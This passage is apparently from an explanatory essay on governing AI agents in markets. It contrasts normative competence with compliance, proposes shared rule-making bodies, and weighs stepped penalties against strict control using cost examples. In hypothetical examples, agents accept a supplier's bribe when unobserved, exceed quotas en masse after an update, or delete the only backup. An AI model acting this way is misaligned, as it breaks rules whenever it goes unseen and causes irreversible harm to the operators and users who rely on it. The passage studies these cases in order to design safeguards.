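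Hadfield and colleagues therefore propose building two qualities into agents. Normative competence is the ability to predict what a community will punish and to adjust to it. Normative compliance means following the community's rules even when breaking them would probably go unpunished. A clever knave could have the competence without the compliance. Suppose a supplier has delivered late and offers to send money to the purchasing agent's own account in return for a new contract. A compliant agent would refuse even if it expected nobody to find out, which a merely competent agent might not do.

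Agents can enforce a norm together only if they agree on what breaks it. The proposal includes new bodies, such as citizens' assemblies or expert panels, that would write standards, publish examples and answer questions from agents during their work. A retailers' association, for instance, could commit its members' agents to ignoring politicians who press them to drop a supplier.

In the registry game, an agent that defected to punish a cheat looked like a cheat itself. Shared rulings would help with this weakness of reputation, because other agents could see that the punishment was justified if a recognised body had ruled against the cheat.

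Getting agents to punish at all is the harder problem, because an agent that refuses a good deal gives up the gain. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that self-interested agents might do it if others punished those who didn't, or to show support for an order they benefit from. They offer this as a research programme and have not tested it on AI agents. Shared enforcement would also make mistakes more harmful, since a wrong ruling could shut a knight out of every market. A platform that adopts the idea needs a quick way to appeal, and Ayres and Braithwaite likewise insist on a right of appeal to independent courts.

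### When one violation is too many

Penalties that rise in steps let knaves commit some violations before they stop, an average of four each in the quota example. If 5 per cent of 1,000 agents are knaves, they commit 200 violations. Suppose strict control from the start would prevent all of these but cost 20 per agent in checks, delays and lost goodwill, or 20,000 altogether. Stepped penalties are then the better choice if each violation does less than 100 of harm. If each violation is an excess download that does 50 of harm, the total is 10,000. If each violation instead exposed a patient's medical records and did 10,000 of harm, the total would be 2 million, a hundred times the cost of strict control.

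Warnings also need time to work. If the 50 knaves all run on one model and the same update made them knaves, they may all exceed their quotas on the same night. The registry would then lose 2,500 units before it had sent any notices. Harm to a shared pool can grow faster than the total draw, so the registry needs a ceiling on the total draw that no warning or appeal can raise that night.

Hume's maxim should therefore apply from the start when a single violation could cause irreversible damage, as when an agent deletes the only backup or fishes a stock below the level from which it can recover. It should also apply when the violation would be discovered too late, or when the agent will never come back. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a profit-seeker the regulator meets only once. When an offence is so profitable that no penalty would deter it, they recommend taking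 away the offender's ability to commit it. They want institutions that "protect us against knaves while leaving space for the nurturing of civic virtue".

A platform can apply both approaches to the same agent, because the choice depends on the action. For example, it can deny every agent, including its own, permission to delete backups, and send a polite notice to an agent that downloads too much. The ban is less likely to offend operators if it also binds the platform, since in the experiments on people a required minimum stopped reducing effort when it applied to both sides.
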